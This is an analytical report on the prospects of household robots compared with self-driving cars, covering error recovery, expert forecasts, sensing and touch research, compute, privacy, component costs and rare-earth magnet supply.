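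The risk of injuring someone limits how fast a self-driving car company can expand. "If we injure even one person, it'll be worldwide headline news," Musk said on Tesla's second-quarter earnings call, adding that regulators would immediately clamp down. A company whose robot folds shirts badly can let it keep trying, hundreds of times if necessary, until it improves.

### What a second try is worth

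Suppose that a chore has $n$ steps and the robot gets each one right first time with probability $p$. The robot, or a person, then notices and fixes a share $r$ of the failures. The probability of finishing the chore is

$$P = \left[p + (1-p)\,r\right]^n$$

If a task has 20 steps and a robot has a 90% chance of success at each, a robot that never recovers from a failed step completes the task 12% of the time. If it recovers from nine failures in ten, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the robot completes the task 82% of the time.

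| Right first time | Failures fixed | Success per step | 20-step chore finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | None | 90% | 12% |
| 90% | Half | 95% | 36% |
| 90% | Nine in ten | 99% | 82% |
| 99% | None | 99% | 82% |
| 99% | Nine in ten | 99.9% | 98% |

Fixing nine failures in ten is as useful as making the robot ten times less likely to fail. It may well be easier too, since a robot that can't reliably grip a sock can perhaps still see that the sock is on the floor. A robot with mediocre skills can therefore be quite useful if it checks its work, which makes Levine's argument about mistakes a strong one.

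The formula assumes that steps fail independently, but real failures tend to cluster. In poor light, the robot may misjudge a cup's position and then misjudge it again on the second attempt, which makes $r$ lower than it would be in a well-lit laboratory.

Clustering can also make an average misleading. A robot that never failed in half of all homes but failed at 20% of steps in the other half, with no recovery, would still average 90% success per step. It would finish the 20-step chore about 51% of the time, compared with 12% if failures were spread evenly across homes. But in the difficult homes it would finish only about once in 87 attempts, and customers there could reasonably return it.

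Levine's point about people nearby is more convincing for a workplace, where a company can pay one person to look after several robots, than for a family that bought a robot to save time. A robot that succeeds at each step 90% of the time will fail twice, on average, in a 20-step chore. The owner's corrections are useful for training, but an owner who has to get up twice whenever the robot empties the dishwasher may decide that it's less trouble to empty it by hand.

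A robot can also finish a chore but do harm along the way. A robot that does five such chores a day takes 100 steps and makes ten mistakes. If one mistake in a thousand can't be undone, the household will have one of these about every 100 days. The formula would count a broken vase and a scalded child each as one failed step.

### Where homes are harder than roads

Levine accepts that some household tasks are "very safety-critical". A pan of oil can catch fire, and a kettle can scald a toddler. If a robot hands somebody the wrong tablets and they swallow them, an apology and a second attempt won't help. (A later section covers how robots can injure people directly.)

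A maker can avoid many of these dangers by restricting the robot to certain jobs. This is an advantage over driving, because a robotaxi has to deal with pedestrians, while the maker of a laundry robot can keep it away from the stove and the medicine cupboard. The maker can't keep children and pets away from the robot, though. The restrictions also make the robot less general. A robot that runs the house will have to cook, and the argument that mistakes are recoverable is much weaker for cooking. Levine's reply therefore works best for the narrow jobs that a single-task robot could also do.

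Another problem is that many of a household robot's mistakes may go unnoticed. Levine told Patel that a badly folded T-shirt is obvious, whereas a person may never find out that a chatbot's answer was wrong. But a robot might also cut up raw chicken and then wipe the chopping board instead of washing it. The board would look clean, and if somebody fell ill two days later, the family might not connect the illness with it.

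Such a mistake can teach the robot the wrong behaviour. In filtered fine-tuning, described earlier, a policy imitates its own successful attempts. This method would count the wiped board as a success and train the robot to do the same again.

Cars can have the same problem. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records that on 9 October the regulator opened a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner sent links to three videos, and the file lists no crashes or injuries. If the allegation is right, counting crashes would not have revealed the fault, which came to light because other people could see the cars. Far fewer people would see a robot's faults in a private kitchen.

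Homes also vary more than roads. Road signs, lane markings and traffic lights follow standards, and Waymo can use a single map of Phoenix for every passenger in the city, whereas a map of one family's kitchen is useful only in that home. But a household robot works in the same few rooms every day and can learn where the mugs go, so the variety is hardest for it in its first weeks. The variety remains a problem for the maker, which has to support thousands of different homes at once.

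Driving is a single task with fairly clear rules, and data about it is abundant. A car maker can record its customers' driving through the same cameras and controls that its software will later use. People also wash dishes every day, but doing so by hand produces no motor commands for a robot to copy.

Levine's comments on data make the history of self-driving cars look more relevant to robots. He told Patel that collecting more of the same kind of data could take a robot from 10 tasks to 100. But a useful robot must also be fast, robust and able to handle unusual situations, and his company had not yet worked out which data would achieve that. Self-driving cars had only one task to learn and still took more than a decade, mostly because of unusual situations. A household robot would need similar robustness at many tasks, although it could get by with far less for tasks like folding laundry.

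A home is probably an easier place than a road for a robot to begin learning, if the first jobs are harmless and the results are easy to see. The advantage shrinks as the robot takes on more of the housework.

### Two forecasts

In September 2025, Levine gave a median estimate of five years for a robot that could run a house as well as a human housekeeper, meaning he thought it equally likely to arrive before or after 2030. He described a robot that makes dinner for 6 p.m., has the laundry ready on Saturdays, asks on Mondays what to buy, and keeps this up for six months or a year. He expected a robot to be doing something useful for real customers much sooner, and hoped this would take only one or two years.

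Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, gives a later date for what seems to be an easier goal. Rachman and colleagues quote him in November 2026 as saying it will be "between 5 to 10 years" before robots are part of daily life, or roughly 2031 to 2036. A robot that only folds laundry or carries trays round a care home might fit that description. If so, the two men disagree by more than the gap between their dates, because Levine expects a complete housekeeper by about the time Tan expects robots to start becoming common.

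However, the comparison is loose, because Levine gave a median and Tan a range, and Tan didn't say what the robots would do or how many people would have one. Both work for organisations that build robot models, so neither has an obvious reason to be pessimistic.

Three years ago, Tan would have said "Probably not in my lifetime". Two years ago, he would have said "Maybe 10 years", or about 2034, which is near the middle of his current range. His forecast changed a lot in one year but has hardly moved in the two since, despite rapid progress in AI.

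Less than four of Levine's five years remain. His more modest hope has partly come true, since Almond has used one of his company's models to finish parts for its own robots. But in May Levine still described his company's trials as experiments, and Rachman and colleagues write that versatile robots "remain glitchy".

A robot housekeeper is much further off. If a robot using π0.7, which succeeds on 60–80% of unseen tasks, also noticed and fixed nine in ten of its failures, it would complete 96–98% of those tasks. That assumption is generous, because nobody has shown that it can do this in a home. With 20 such tasks a day, it would complete all 20 on about 44–67% of days. It would do better on familiar tasks, but 2030 still looks optimistic for a robot that runs a house without help. Tan's range looks more realistic for robots that do a few household jobs well.

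## What must a household robot sense, compared with a self-driving car?

A self-driving car has to see much further than a household robot, because it takes far longer to stop. Suppose that a machine moving at speed $v$ needs a time $t$ to react to an obstacle and then slows down at a steady rate $a$. It covers a distance $vt$ before the brakes start to work. Braking takes another $v/a$ seconds at an average speed of $v/2$, so the total stopping distance is

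$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) needs about 65 metres to stop if it reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². A robot moving at 1 m/s needs about 0.45 metres if it reacts in 0.2 seconds and slows at 2 m/s².

The car needs even more distance to stop in bad conditions, about 169 metres on snow that allows only 2 m/s² of braking, and an oncoming vehicle closes the gap faster. This helps explain why Waymo (2024) built its current sensors to see up to 500 metres. A household robot needs very little of that range.

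A household robot does need some margin, though. 1X lists a walking speed of 1.4 m/s and a top running speed of 6.2 m/s for its home humanoid, NEO. With the same reaction time and braking, NEO would stop within 0.8 metres when walking but would need nearly 11 metres when running, which is longer than most living rooms. People also move towards robots. A robot at 1 m/s takes 0.7 seconds to stop, during which a child running at 3 m/s covers 2.1 metres. Counting the robot's own movement, it has to notice the child from about 2.5 metres away.

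NEO's hands can move at up to 8 m/s. At that speed a hand travels 1.6 metres during a 0.2-second reaction, which is further than the arm can reach. The robot therefore has to detect anyone nearby, including beside or behind it, and keep its arms slow while they are there. Longer-range sensors wouldn't help, because anyone within the arm's reach is already too close for the robot to react in time.

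### What is hard to sense at close range

Ordinary cameras are much more useful at short range because each pixel covers less of the scene. A camera with a 90° field of view sees a strip twice as wide as its distance from the scene. Ai and colleagues shrink each image to 448 by 448 pixels before π0.7 uses it. At that resolution, one pixel from a 90° camera would cover a width of 2 mm at 0.45 metres and 29 cm at 65 metres.

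Depth is easier too. Two cameras side by side can measure distance by comparing where the same point appears in each image. The error is roughly

$$\delta z \approx \frac{z^2\,\delta p}{f\,b}$$

where $z$ is the distance, $\delta p$ the error in matching the point, $f$ the focal length in pixels and $b$ the gap between the cameras. Take a gap of 6 cm, a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a matching error of half a pixel. The depth error is about 2 mm at half a metre and 35 metres at 65 metres, which is useless. A car therefore needs cameras much further apart, software that judges distance in other ways, or lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

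Some things are hard to see at any distance. A robot's fingers hide the object it is holding. Clear glass mostly shows whatever is behind it, so a stereo camera may match the wrong points between its two images, and a laser beam may go straight through. A side view of a mug doesn't show whether it is full. Cloth has no fixed outline, and a robot may not be able to see whether it has pinched one layer of a shirt or two.

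Force and touch sensing can help with several of these. A force sensor in the wrist or arm can measure a mug's weight to determine whether it is full or empty. Touch sensors on the fingers measure where an object presses and whether it is starting to slip. 1X's *NEO's Hands* (2026) describes vision alone as insufficient for small, transparent, deformable or hidden objects. 1X has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells a robot with touch-sensing hands, but the physical reasons are sound.

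### What current machines carry

Figure 03, a home robot from another humanoid maker, Figure, has a camera in each palm for when its main cameras are blocked, such as when it reaches into a cupboard. Its fingertip sensors respond to a force of three grams, about the weight of a paperclip. π0.7's robots have simpler hands with two parallel fingers, and the model receives no input from touch sensors.

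| Machine | Cameras | Lidar and radar | Force, touch and sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, current system | 13 | 4 lidars, 6 radars | External microphones |
| Tesla's robotaxis | Cameras around the car | No lidar | Not compared here |
| Ai and colleagues' robots | One at the front, one on each wrist, one at the rear of mobile robots | None among the model's inputs | Joint positions |
| 1X's NEO | Two 8.85-megapixel fisheye cameras | None listed | Touch-sensing hands, force-sensing joints, four microphones |
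| Figure 03 | Main cameras and one in each palm | None listed | Fingertip touch sensors, microphone |

The two humanoids devote sensors to their hands, which a car doesn't need to do, but they may be worse than a car at detecting people behind them. NEO can turn its head, and its microphones may help it locate someone who speaks, but a toddler sitting quietly behind its feet is harder to detect.

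The main dispute over self-driving car sensors is whether cameras are enough. Waymo (2026) argues that they aren't, because rain, dirt and ice can obscure a lens. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark, while radar measures speed and works well in rain and snow. If one kind of sensor performs poorly, the others can still detect a pedestrian.

Tesla relies on cameras. Those on its current cars have 5 megapixels, compared with 17 megapixels for Waymo's, according to *Waymo's next-gen robotaxi is ready for passengers* (although that article also puts the number of Waymo cameras at 16 instead of 13). Tesla's driverless record is still too short to show whether cameras alone are enough.

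Waymo has also cut its total number of sensors by 42%, including a reduction from 29 cameras to 13 and from five lidars to four, according to Electrek. It still uses cameras, lidar and radar, and keeping all three matters more for redundancy than the number of each. Waymo says that lidar and radar have become much cheaper, so cost is a weaker objection to them than it was.

The case for lidar is weaker in a home than on the road, because there is no fog or road spray and a robot can switch on a light. Many robot vacuums carry a small lidar to map rooms, so short-range lidar is affordable, but a scanner that measures a single horizontal slice will miss a table top above it. A kitchen robot still needs some backup for its cameras, because steam or a splash of sauce can block a camera's view.

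### Does dexterity need touch?

Brooks argues that human dexterity depends on a sense of touch far richer than any robot has. A hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. He describes a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

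She does succeed in the end, though. She could still feel the forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand, and she had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips. The demonstration shows that losing touch makes a person slow and clumsy, but it doesn't establish that a machine trained without touch can't do the job.

He also argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers already had good ways to record those signals and prepare them for a computer. They have no comparable tradition of recording, storing and replaying touch. A company that trains robots on video alone may therefore be collecting the wrong data, however much it collects.

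Others have got surprisingly far with cameras. Patel visited Physical Intelligence and found it "shocking how much you can do" with a two-fingered gripper. Brooks largely accepts this for laundry. He quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who explains that a robot folding a towel can see its grip, needs little force at the wrist and can be off by a centimetre or more. But π0.7 also makes espresso, which involves locking a metal filter holder into the machine. It is harder to argue that this job needs no sense of touch.

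Joint positions may give π0.7 a crude substitute for touch. If a controller commands a gripper to close and the fingers stop early, something is between them, and the difference between the commanded and actual positions roughly indicates the force. This provides more information about contact than a camera does, though much less than a fingertip can sense.

### What happened when researchers added touch

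Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026), in *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, compared the two directly at the Toyota Research Institute. They fitted a robot's gripper with two low-cost pads, each with a grid of 32 by 16 pressure readings. (That is 512 points, about half the number of receptors in a human fingertip, though the receptors also come in several kinds.) They then trained policies on the same demonstrations, about 200 per task, with and without the pads and the wrist camera. All the policies kept two other camera views, and each made 60 attempts at each of these tasks:

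| Task | Neither | Wrist camera only | Touch only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a marker out of an opaque bag | 21.7% | 50.0% | 81.7% | 71.7% |
| Inserting a plug into a socket | 15.0% | 33.3% | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 21.7% | 46.7% | 71.7% | 65.0% |

Touch did better than the wrist camera on all three tasks, and the difference was statistically significant for the bag and the whiteboard. Once the robot had touch, the wrist camera added no clear benefit. Touch also helped with pushing a straw through a lid, raising success from 43.3% to 65.0% even though the wrist camera could see the opening. On a simpler task, placing a rigid block in a box, success was 60% with or without touch. The experiment used one robot, one kind of pad and one training run per policy, so the sizes of these effects could change.

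Other experiments from 2026 found gains of a similar size. In *TacPAC* (2026), a policy succeeded in 64% of attempts at five real tasks with touch and 22% without it. *τ: Learning Touch-Augmented Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that the robot needed touch for the steps after the grasp. Removing the touch module cut success on whole tasks from 71.25% to 28.75%, but the robot still grasped and picked up the objects every time.

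These results support Brooks on delicate work, but they overstate how much touch would help with ordinary chores, because the researchers chose tasks in which contact matters. Much of tidying a living room is closer to putting a block in a box.

His argument about data now looks weaker. *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that adding recordings of human touch to a fixed amount of robot data improved success on three contact-heavy tasks. *SimpleTouch* (2026) averaged 77.5% success on six tasks, with 50 demonstrations of each and without pretraining the policy on touch. Neither result comes close to human dexterity, but robots evidently don't need internet-scale touch data to benefit from touch, at least when they learn one task at a time.

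### Why a touch sensor may make no difference

Adding touch can also fail to improve performance. In the *TacPAC* experiments, one policy that used touch succeeded 22% of the time, while π0.5 succeeded 36% of the time with cameras alone. In *TacInno*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason by switching off the touch input during tests. Some policies did about as well without it, so they had hardly been using it.

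Li and colleagues suggest that much of what a touch sensor measures is predictable. When a gripper closes on a can, its soft fingertips flatten, and a policy that has seen the can and knows its own movements could have worked that out. They split the change in the touch reading, $\Delta X$, into two parts:

$$\Delta X = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta X \mid X, o, a\right] + \nu$$

The first part is the change that a model could predict from the current touch reading $X$, the camera images $o$ and the robot's movements $a$. The remainder, $\nu$, is the change it could not predict, such as the first signs of a slip. During training, one network compresses $\nu$ into a 16-bit code, and the policy learns to predict both that code and the robot's next movements. This pushes the policy to use the touch information that cameras can't supply. After training, the robot doesn't need the code.

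In six simulated tasks, this policy averaged 87.5%, compared with 47.5% for π0.5 without touch. A simpler touch-equipped version of π0.5 averaged 60.2%, but was worse than the original at inserting an object into a hole. The way a model combines its senses also matters on real robots. In *ForeTac-VLA* (2026), adding touch data to the model's other inputs raised success from 58.75% to 68.75%, and a better method of combining them raised it to 80%.

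A policy that relies on touch can fail without it. When Li and colleagues switched off their policy's touch input, its success rate at lifting a can fell from 88% to zero. A household robot trained this way would need to detect a broken fingertip sensor and stop using that hand for delicate work.

### The cost of another sensor

Every sensor adds parts, wiring and another possible point of failure. If each sensor has a 2% chance of failing in a year, the chance of at least one failure is 18% for a robot with 10 sensors and 45% for one with 30. Fingertips get especially heavy wear because they press, rub and get wet all day. Figure developed its own touch sensor after finding that existing ones could not withstand real use.

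Processing more inputs also takes more computing. π0.7 can take more than three times as long to respond when engineers add pictures of the intended result and a memory of past images.

A new sensor can make old data less useful too. If Physical Intelligence fitted touch sensors to all its robots, its existing recordings would have no touch readings, though it could leave that input blank. Ai and colleagues do something similar with the rear camera, removing its image from 30% of training examples so that the model can work without it. But a model that learns mostly from recordings without touch may still ignore touch, as the policies in Li and colleagues' tests did. Replacing a sensor can make even recent data outdated. Yang and colleagues found that their pads' baseline reading varied after replacement, so a policy may misinterpret a new fingertip's readings until somebody recalibrates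 the sensor.

All this favours robots with few sensors, as long as nobody is relying on the extra ones for safety. If two sensors cover the same area and each has a 2% chance of failing in a year, the chance that both fail is 0.04% if the failures are independent. But two identical cameras above a boiling pan can steam up together. A camera and a lidar, or a camera and a pressure-sensitive bumper, are less likely to fail for the same reason. A maker that removes the second sensor to save money may also remove part of the robot's safety case, the evidence-based argument that it is safe enough to sell.

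### Sensors that stop the machine

The sensors that make a robot skilful are often different from those that make it safe. A learned policy can tolerate an occasional blurred camera image because another arrives a moment later, but a safety system has to work even when the policy is wrong.

Factories often give a robot a separate safety system. A laser scanner detects a person entering the area and signals a simple controller, which slows or stops the robot whatever its main software is doing. An independent body can certify such a system because it has one narrow job. Engineers can list the ways the scanner might fail, which they can't do for a policy with 5 billion parameters, and design the controller to stop the robot in each case.

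An extra camera may therefore make a robot better at loading the dishwasher without strengthening its safety case at all, and a certified scanner may contribute nothing to its dexterity. The safety entries in 1X's specification for NEO describe a soft body, covered joints and light drives, but no certified sensor that stops the robot. Stopping is also more complicated for a humanoid than for an arm bolted to the floor, since a humanoid that loses power may fall over. (A later section covers the safety standards.)

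### On board or in the cloud

Ai and colleagues run π0.7 on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that can draw up to 700 watts. NEO's battery holds 842 watt-hours and lasts four hours, so the whole robot uses about 210 watts on average. An H100 running at full power would drain that battery in about 72 minutes, even if the robot's motors used no power. π0.7 sometimes uses generated pictures as goals, and producing each one takes 1.25 seconds on four H100s.

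A maker can run a smaller model on the robot or send the work to computers elsewhere. NEO carries an Nvidia Jetson Thor, a computer designed for robots, and also has Wi-Fi and 5G. Figure's model runs entirely on two low-power graphics chips inside the robot, according to the robot catalogue Humanoid.guide.

Levine expects both approaches. He told Patel that cheap robots would probably do some of their computing remotely and fall back on a "dumber reactive mode" when the connection is poor, while robots that can't rely on a connection, such as those working outdoors, would carry more expensive computers. He also thinks that a robot may need surprisingly little computation at each moment, because it can plan a movement in advance and then make only small corrections.

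A robot must make some corrections faster than a remote computer can respond. A glass in free fall drops about 8 cm in the 127 milliseconds that π0.7 can take to respond, not counting network delay. Yang and colleagues' touch pads supply a reading about every 10 milliseconds, and in that time the glass drops half a millimetre. A robot therefore needs a fast grip reflex on board, even if a remote model selects which glass to pick up. Delay also lengthens the stopping distance, by 10 cm for every extra 100 milliseconds at 1 m/s.

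A robot that loses its Wi-Fi connection completely cannot always freeze safely, because it may be holding a pan of hot oil over a lit hob. Its reactive mode must be able to put the pan down somewhere safe, which requires working cameras, a sense of its own grip and some understanding of the kitchen.

### Cameras in the home

Robot vacuums already pose a privacy problem. *Robot vacuums have a major privacy problem you should be aware of* (Godwin, 2026) warns that a vacuum can capture a lot of information about a home, and *Robot Vacuums Have A Big Problem With Privacy* (Corbett, 2026) adds that the data may be vulnerable to hackers. A humanoid sees far more than a vacuum. NEO is about 1.68 metres tall, so its cameras can see a letter left on a desk, and it can open a drawer and look inside.

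Company employees may also see inside the home. Fortune (2026) reports that for complicated jobs, such as cleaning a bathroom, a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset controls NEO and sees through its cameras. The customer has to trust that employee as well as the company's security.

Processing images on board would keep them in the house, but it would also deprive the maker of the recordings of real homes it needs to train and improve its robots. Many families would prefer not to share those recordings. Figure 03 can upload data wirelessly at 10 gigabits a second, fast enough to send a terabyte in under 14 minutes, and Figure intends the whole fleet to contribute training data.

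Makers could collect less data. One of NEO's cameras captures about 44 times as many pixels as π0.7 uses from each image, so a robot with a similar model could discard most of the detail before sending anything. However, Levine expects higher-resolution images to improve the models, which gives companies a reason to keep that detail. Touch data is less intrusive because a pressure pad doesn't record faces, and Yang and colleagues' results suggest that some robots could do without wrist cameras, though their robot still needed its other two camera views. A family worried about privacy can buy a vacuum without a camera, but every general-purpose robot described here needs cameras.

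## What do materials and parts cost, and can software replace expensive hardware?

Unitree spent about $9,000 on making each humanoid it sold in 2025 and charged about $24,500 for it, on average. These figures come from Unitree's prospectus of May 2026, the document it published for investors before selling shares. The company sold 5,215 humanoids for 868 million yuan, and they cost 320 million yuan to make, or about 61,300 yuan each. (The dollar amounts use about 6.8 yuan to the dollar, the rate in Global Times' *Shanghai Stock Exchange to review Unitree Robotics IPO on June 1* (2026).)

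Audited accounts are better evidence than bank estimates. Goldman Sachs has estimated what humanoids cost to make, but eWeek's *How Much Does a Humanoid Robot Cost?* warns that the estimates date from 2024 and don't describe a robot built today. Still, Unitree's average is probably low for a household robot, because its best seller, the G1, is smaller than an adult, and a full-size robot with dexterous hands would need more and stronger parts.

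The bill of materials is the cost of the parts and materials in one unit, before assembly, software and profit. Across all Unitree's products, including its robot dogs, materials made up 82% of production costs, labour 8% and factory overheads 10%. If the 82% share applied to a humanoid, its bill of materials would be about $7,400. The actual figure is probably somewhat higher, because Unitree reports that materials are a larger share of the cost for humanoids than for its other products.

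### Where the money goes

Half of Unitree's spending on materials in 2025 went on mechanical parts, such as castings, machined metal and plastic. Electronic components and electrical items, the latter including wiring and batteries, accounted for 22% each. Raw metals and other basic materials accounted for less than 1%. Unitree makes its own motors and gearboxes, so their cost is spread across these categories.

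The best available figures for cost by function are consultants' estimates. The table applies the cost shares from McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* to a $7,400 bill of materials. The dollar amounts are rough because McKinsey's shares describe humanoids in general.

| Part | Estimated share | On a $7,400 bill | On a wheeled robot with two arms |
|---|---|---|---|
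| Actuators: motors, gears, screws and their magnets | 40–60% | $3,000–4,400 | No leg joints, but wheel motors and often a lift |
| Sensors | 10–20% | $700–1,500 | Similar |
| Computer and controls | 10–15% | $700–1,100 | Similar |
| Frame | 5–10% | $400–700 | Heavier base, which can be plain steel |
| Battery | 5–10% | $400–700 | Can be larger, because weight low down keeps the robot steady |

Wiring, cooling and other items make up the rest. Actuators cost the most because a robot needs dozens of them, and each is a small machine in its own right. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, so a gearbox trades speed for force. With a gear ratio $N$ and an efficiency $\eta$,

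$$\tau_{\text{joint}} = \eta N \tau_{\text{motor}}, \qquad \omega_{\text{joint}} = \frac{\omega_{\text{motor}}}{N}$$

where $\tau$ is turning force and $\omega$ is speed. A motor that produces 1 newton-metre at 3,000 revolutions a minute, with a 50:1 gearbox that is 80% efficient, gives the joint 40 newton-metres at 60 revolutions a minute. The gears have to carry that load in a very small space without slipping or working loose. Some joints use a roller screw instead, which turns the motor's rotation into a straight push.

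Dexterous hands can add a great deal to a robot's cost. Joint actuators account for over 50% of the bill of materials in simple humanoids but only a little over 30% in advanced ones, according to Interact Analysis figures in *BOM Costs*, a page by the robot maker Humanoid. If the joints cost the same in both, the dexterous hands and better sensors would raise the total cost of materials by about two thirds. An advanced robot's joints probably cost more too, so the increase may be larger. A policy that can do the same chores with two-fingered grippers avoids much of this expense.

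A leg usually has about six powered joints, which need strong motors to carry the robot's weight. If the legs contain half the value of the actuators, removing them saves 20–30% of the parts bill, or about $1,500 to $2,200. Replacing them with wheels saves less than that, because the maker has to buy a base, wheel motors and perhaps a lift to raise the arms.

### From $400,000 to $3,000

Levine told Patel that when he started working in robotics in 2014, he used a PR2 research robot that cost $400,000. The arms he later bought for his Berkeley laboratory cost $30,000 each. By 2025 Physical Intelligence was paying about $3,000 per arm, and Levine said the company thought arms could be made for a small fraction of that.

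Comparing the PR2's $400,000 price with $3,000 for a bare arm overstates the fall in cost, because the PR2 was a complete robot with two arms, a wheeled base, sensors and computers. Two of the newer arms would cost $6,000. If the base, lift, battery, cameras and computer cost another $4,000 (an assumption), the hardware would cost $10,000 before assembly, testing or a warranty. That is still only a fortieth of the PR2's price.

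Levine says robot arms have become cheaper because factories make more of them, engineers have got better at designing them, and smarter software can work with less precise hardware. He didn't estimate how much each contributed. Asked whether arms would cost hundreds of dollars by 2030, he deferred to a co-founder, but said the drop in price had surprised him year after year.

Unitree's accounts show a similar trend over a shorter period. Its average humanoid sold for 593,400 yuan in 2023, 260,400 in 2024 and 166,400 in 2025. However, it sold only five in 2023, and much of the later fall came from a switch to the smaller G1. The average cost of making one fell by about 23% between 2024 and 2025, while the price fell by 36%. Prices almost levelled off during 2025. Buyers paid an average of 167,600 yuan in the first nine months, according to saranormous's (2026) unofficial translation of an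 earlier filing, and the full-year average implies about 164,000 in the last three.

郑 (2026), in *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发*, reports that Unitree's managers credit cheaper production and purchasing, and especially making core parts themselves. The humanoids also share parts with Unitree's robot dogs, of which it sold 23,037 in 2025. This supports the earlier point that makers can save through volume without agreeing on a human shape.

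The price could fall further without any new technology, because Unitree keeps 63% of it as gross profit. At a 20% margin, the same humanoid would sell for about $11,300, although this would leave much less money for research. Faster production should help other makers too. Figure went from finishing one robot a day to one an hour in under four months, according to eWeek.

### How sight can replace precision

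A factory arm that repeats a fixed motion can't tell when it has missed. If it has to put a screw in a hole, its gears, bearings and frame must bring it back to the same spot every time. Small errors at the shoulder become large ones at the hand:

$$\delta x \approx r\,\delta\theta$$

where $r$ is the arm's length and $\delta\theta$ the error in the joint angle, in radians. With an arm 0.8 metres long, an error of 0.01° moves the hand by 0.14 mm, while an error of 1° moves it by 14 mm. The first arm needs expensive gears, and the second can have cheap ones with some play in them.

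A robot with the cheap arm can use a camera to detect that its gripper is 14 mm to the left of the cup, then move it right. Suppose each correction removes 70% of the remaining error. The gripper is then 4.2 mm off after one correction, 1.3 mm after two and 0.4 mm after three, which is far more accurate than a cup requires. The camera can't reduce the error much further, because at the resolution π0.7 uses, one pixel of a wrist camera covers about 0.45 mm at 10 cm from the cup.

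Physical Intelligence's results suggest that this works outside the textbook as well, since its robots fold shirts and make espresso with arms that cost a tenth of what Levine used to pay. But the savings on gears bring other costs:

- Corrections take time. At half a second each, three corrections add 25 minutes to a thousand placements, which a family might not notice but a factory would.
- The robot needs cameras and a computer fast enough to run the policy, so some of the money moves from the gearbox to the chips.
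- Very precise tasks need far more training data, as *The Curse of Precision* found.

The robot must also see the error, which is difficult when its own fingers hide the object. Sight is therefore a good substitute for precision in laundry and tidying, but a much poorer one in watch assembly.

### What software can't replace

A robot arm's strength depends on its motors and gears. Holding a 5 kg pot 0.6 metres from the shoulder takes about 29 newton-metres of turning force, plus whatever the arm's own weight requires. A trained control policy can hold the pot closer to the body, and at 0.3 metres the pot requires half as much force to hold up, but training can't compensate for a motor that is too weak even for that.

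NEO's 842 watt-hour battery lasts four hours on a charge, so 1,000 hours of work a year would take 250 full charges, or 750 over three years. Lithium-ion batteries commonly lose about a fifth of their capacity within 500 to 1,000 charges. Software that makes the robot move more smoothly would save some energy, but the owner should probably still expect to replace the battery.

Hands wear out fastest. A robot that grips something every 20 seconds makes 180,000 grips in 1,000 hours. Software can compensate for a slightly loose finger, but not for a broken one. Manufacturers can make parts tougher or cheaper to replace. Unitree reports that its cushioning against falls cuts peak impacts by 30–50% and failures of joints and electronics by at least 30%. *LeRobot Humanoid*, a project by the AI company Hugging Face, is an open design for a two-legged robot with about $2,500 of parts, many of them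 3D-printed so that an owner can print replacements. A set of fingertips that cost $30 and lasted 300 hours would add 10 cents to each hour of work, while a $3,000 hand that lasted a year, at 1,000 hours of work a year, would add $3.

Levine told Patel that he thinks a lot about reliability and cost, partly because cheaper, more reliable robots produce more data. He also said that current AI doesn't push the hardware to its limits. If so, weak joints and short-lived hands will become more of a problem as policies improve, because owners will ask the robots to do more.

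### Less metal than a car, but more magnets

The average humanoid weighs around 60 kg, according to Adamas Intelligence's *The mountains of metals needed for 10 billion humanoid robots*. An electric car contains about 207 kg of battery minerals, copper and rare earths alone, by the International Energy Agency figures in FuelsEurope's *Statistical Report 2026*, compared with about 34 kg in a petrol car. A 1,500 kg car that sells for $30,000 costs $20 a kilogram, whereas a 60 kg robot at Unitree's average price would cost about $400 a kilogram. Metal is therefore not what makes humanoids expensive. Most of the robot's price pays for turning the metal into precise parts, and for profit, and both can shrink as production grows.

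A compact, powerful motor needs strong permanent magnets, usually made of neodymium, iron and boron. Argus reports industry estimates of 3.5 to 4 kg of magnets per humanoid. A typical electric car uses about half as much, according to Policy Gradients' *The robot boom has a magnet problem*. But car motors run hotter, so their magnets need 2.8 times as much of the heavy rare earths, chiefly dysprosium and terbium, per kilogram. Makers would have to build about 26 million humanoids a year to need as much of these heavy rare earths as today's electric cars do. Humanoid shipments are still in the tens of thousands, so robot makers are small customers competing with car makers for the same supply.

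The magnets are cheap. Chinese exporters charged an average of about $48 a kilogram in 2025, according to Metalnomist's *China’s rare earth magnet exports slip in 2025 as controls tighten* (2026), so a humanoid contains roughly $170 to $190 worth. If the price tripled, a $7,400 bill of materials would rise by about 5%. For a car, tripling rare-earth prices would add just 0.1%, according to IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026). A robot maker could bear the 5% increase, but it couldn't finish any robots if it couldn't get magnets at all.

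China made 94% of the world's sintered permanent magnets in 2024, according to the IEA. Reuters' *China's rare earth curbs put trillions at risk, says IEA* reports that China's share of rare-earth refining fell from 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025. Magnet factories are harder to replace, and the IEA expects existing plants elsewhere to meet well below 20% of demand outside China in 2035, even with their planned expansions.

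### The export rules

Two sets of Chinese rules matter to robot makers, but only one currently applies. Since April 2025, exporters have needed a licence for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnet materials that contain them (JD Supra, *China Suspends Export Controls on Certain Critical Minerals and Related Items*). *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (Global Rift, 2026) reports that this requirement is still in force. When it began, magnet exports fell so sharply that some car makers had to halt production. Supply recovered as officials granted licences, and since late 2025 some exporters have been able to get one-year permits for repeated shipments.

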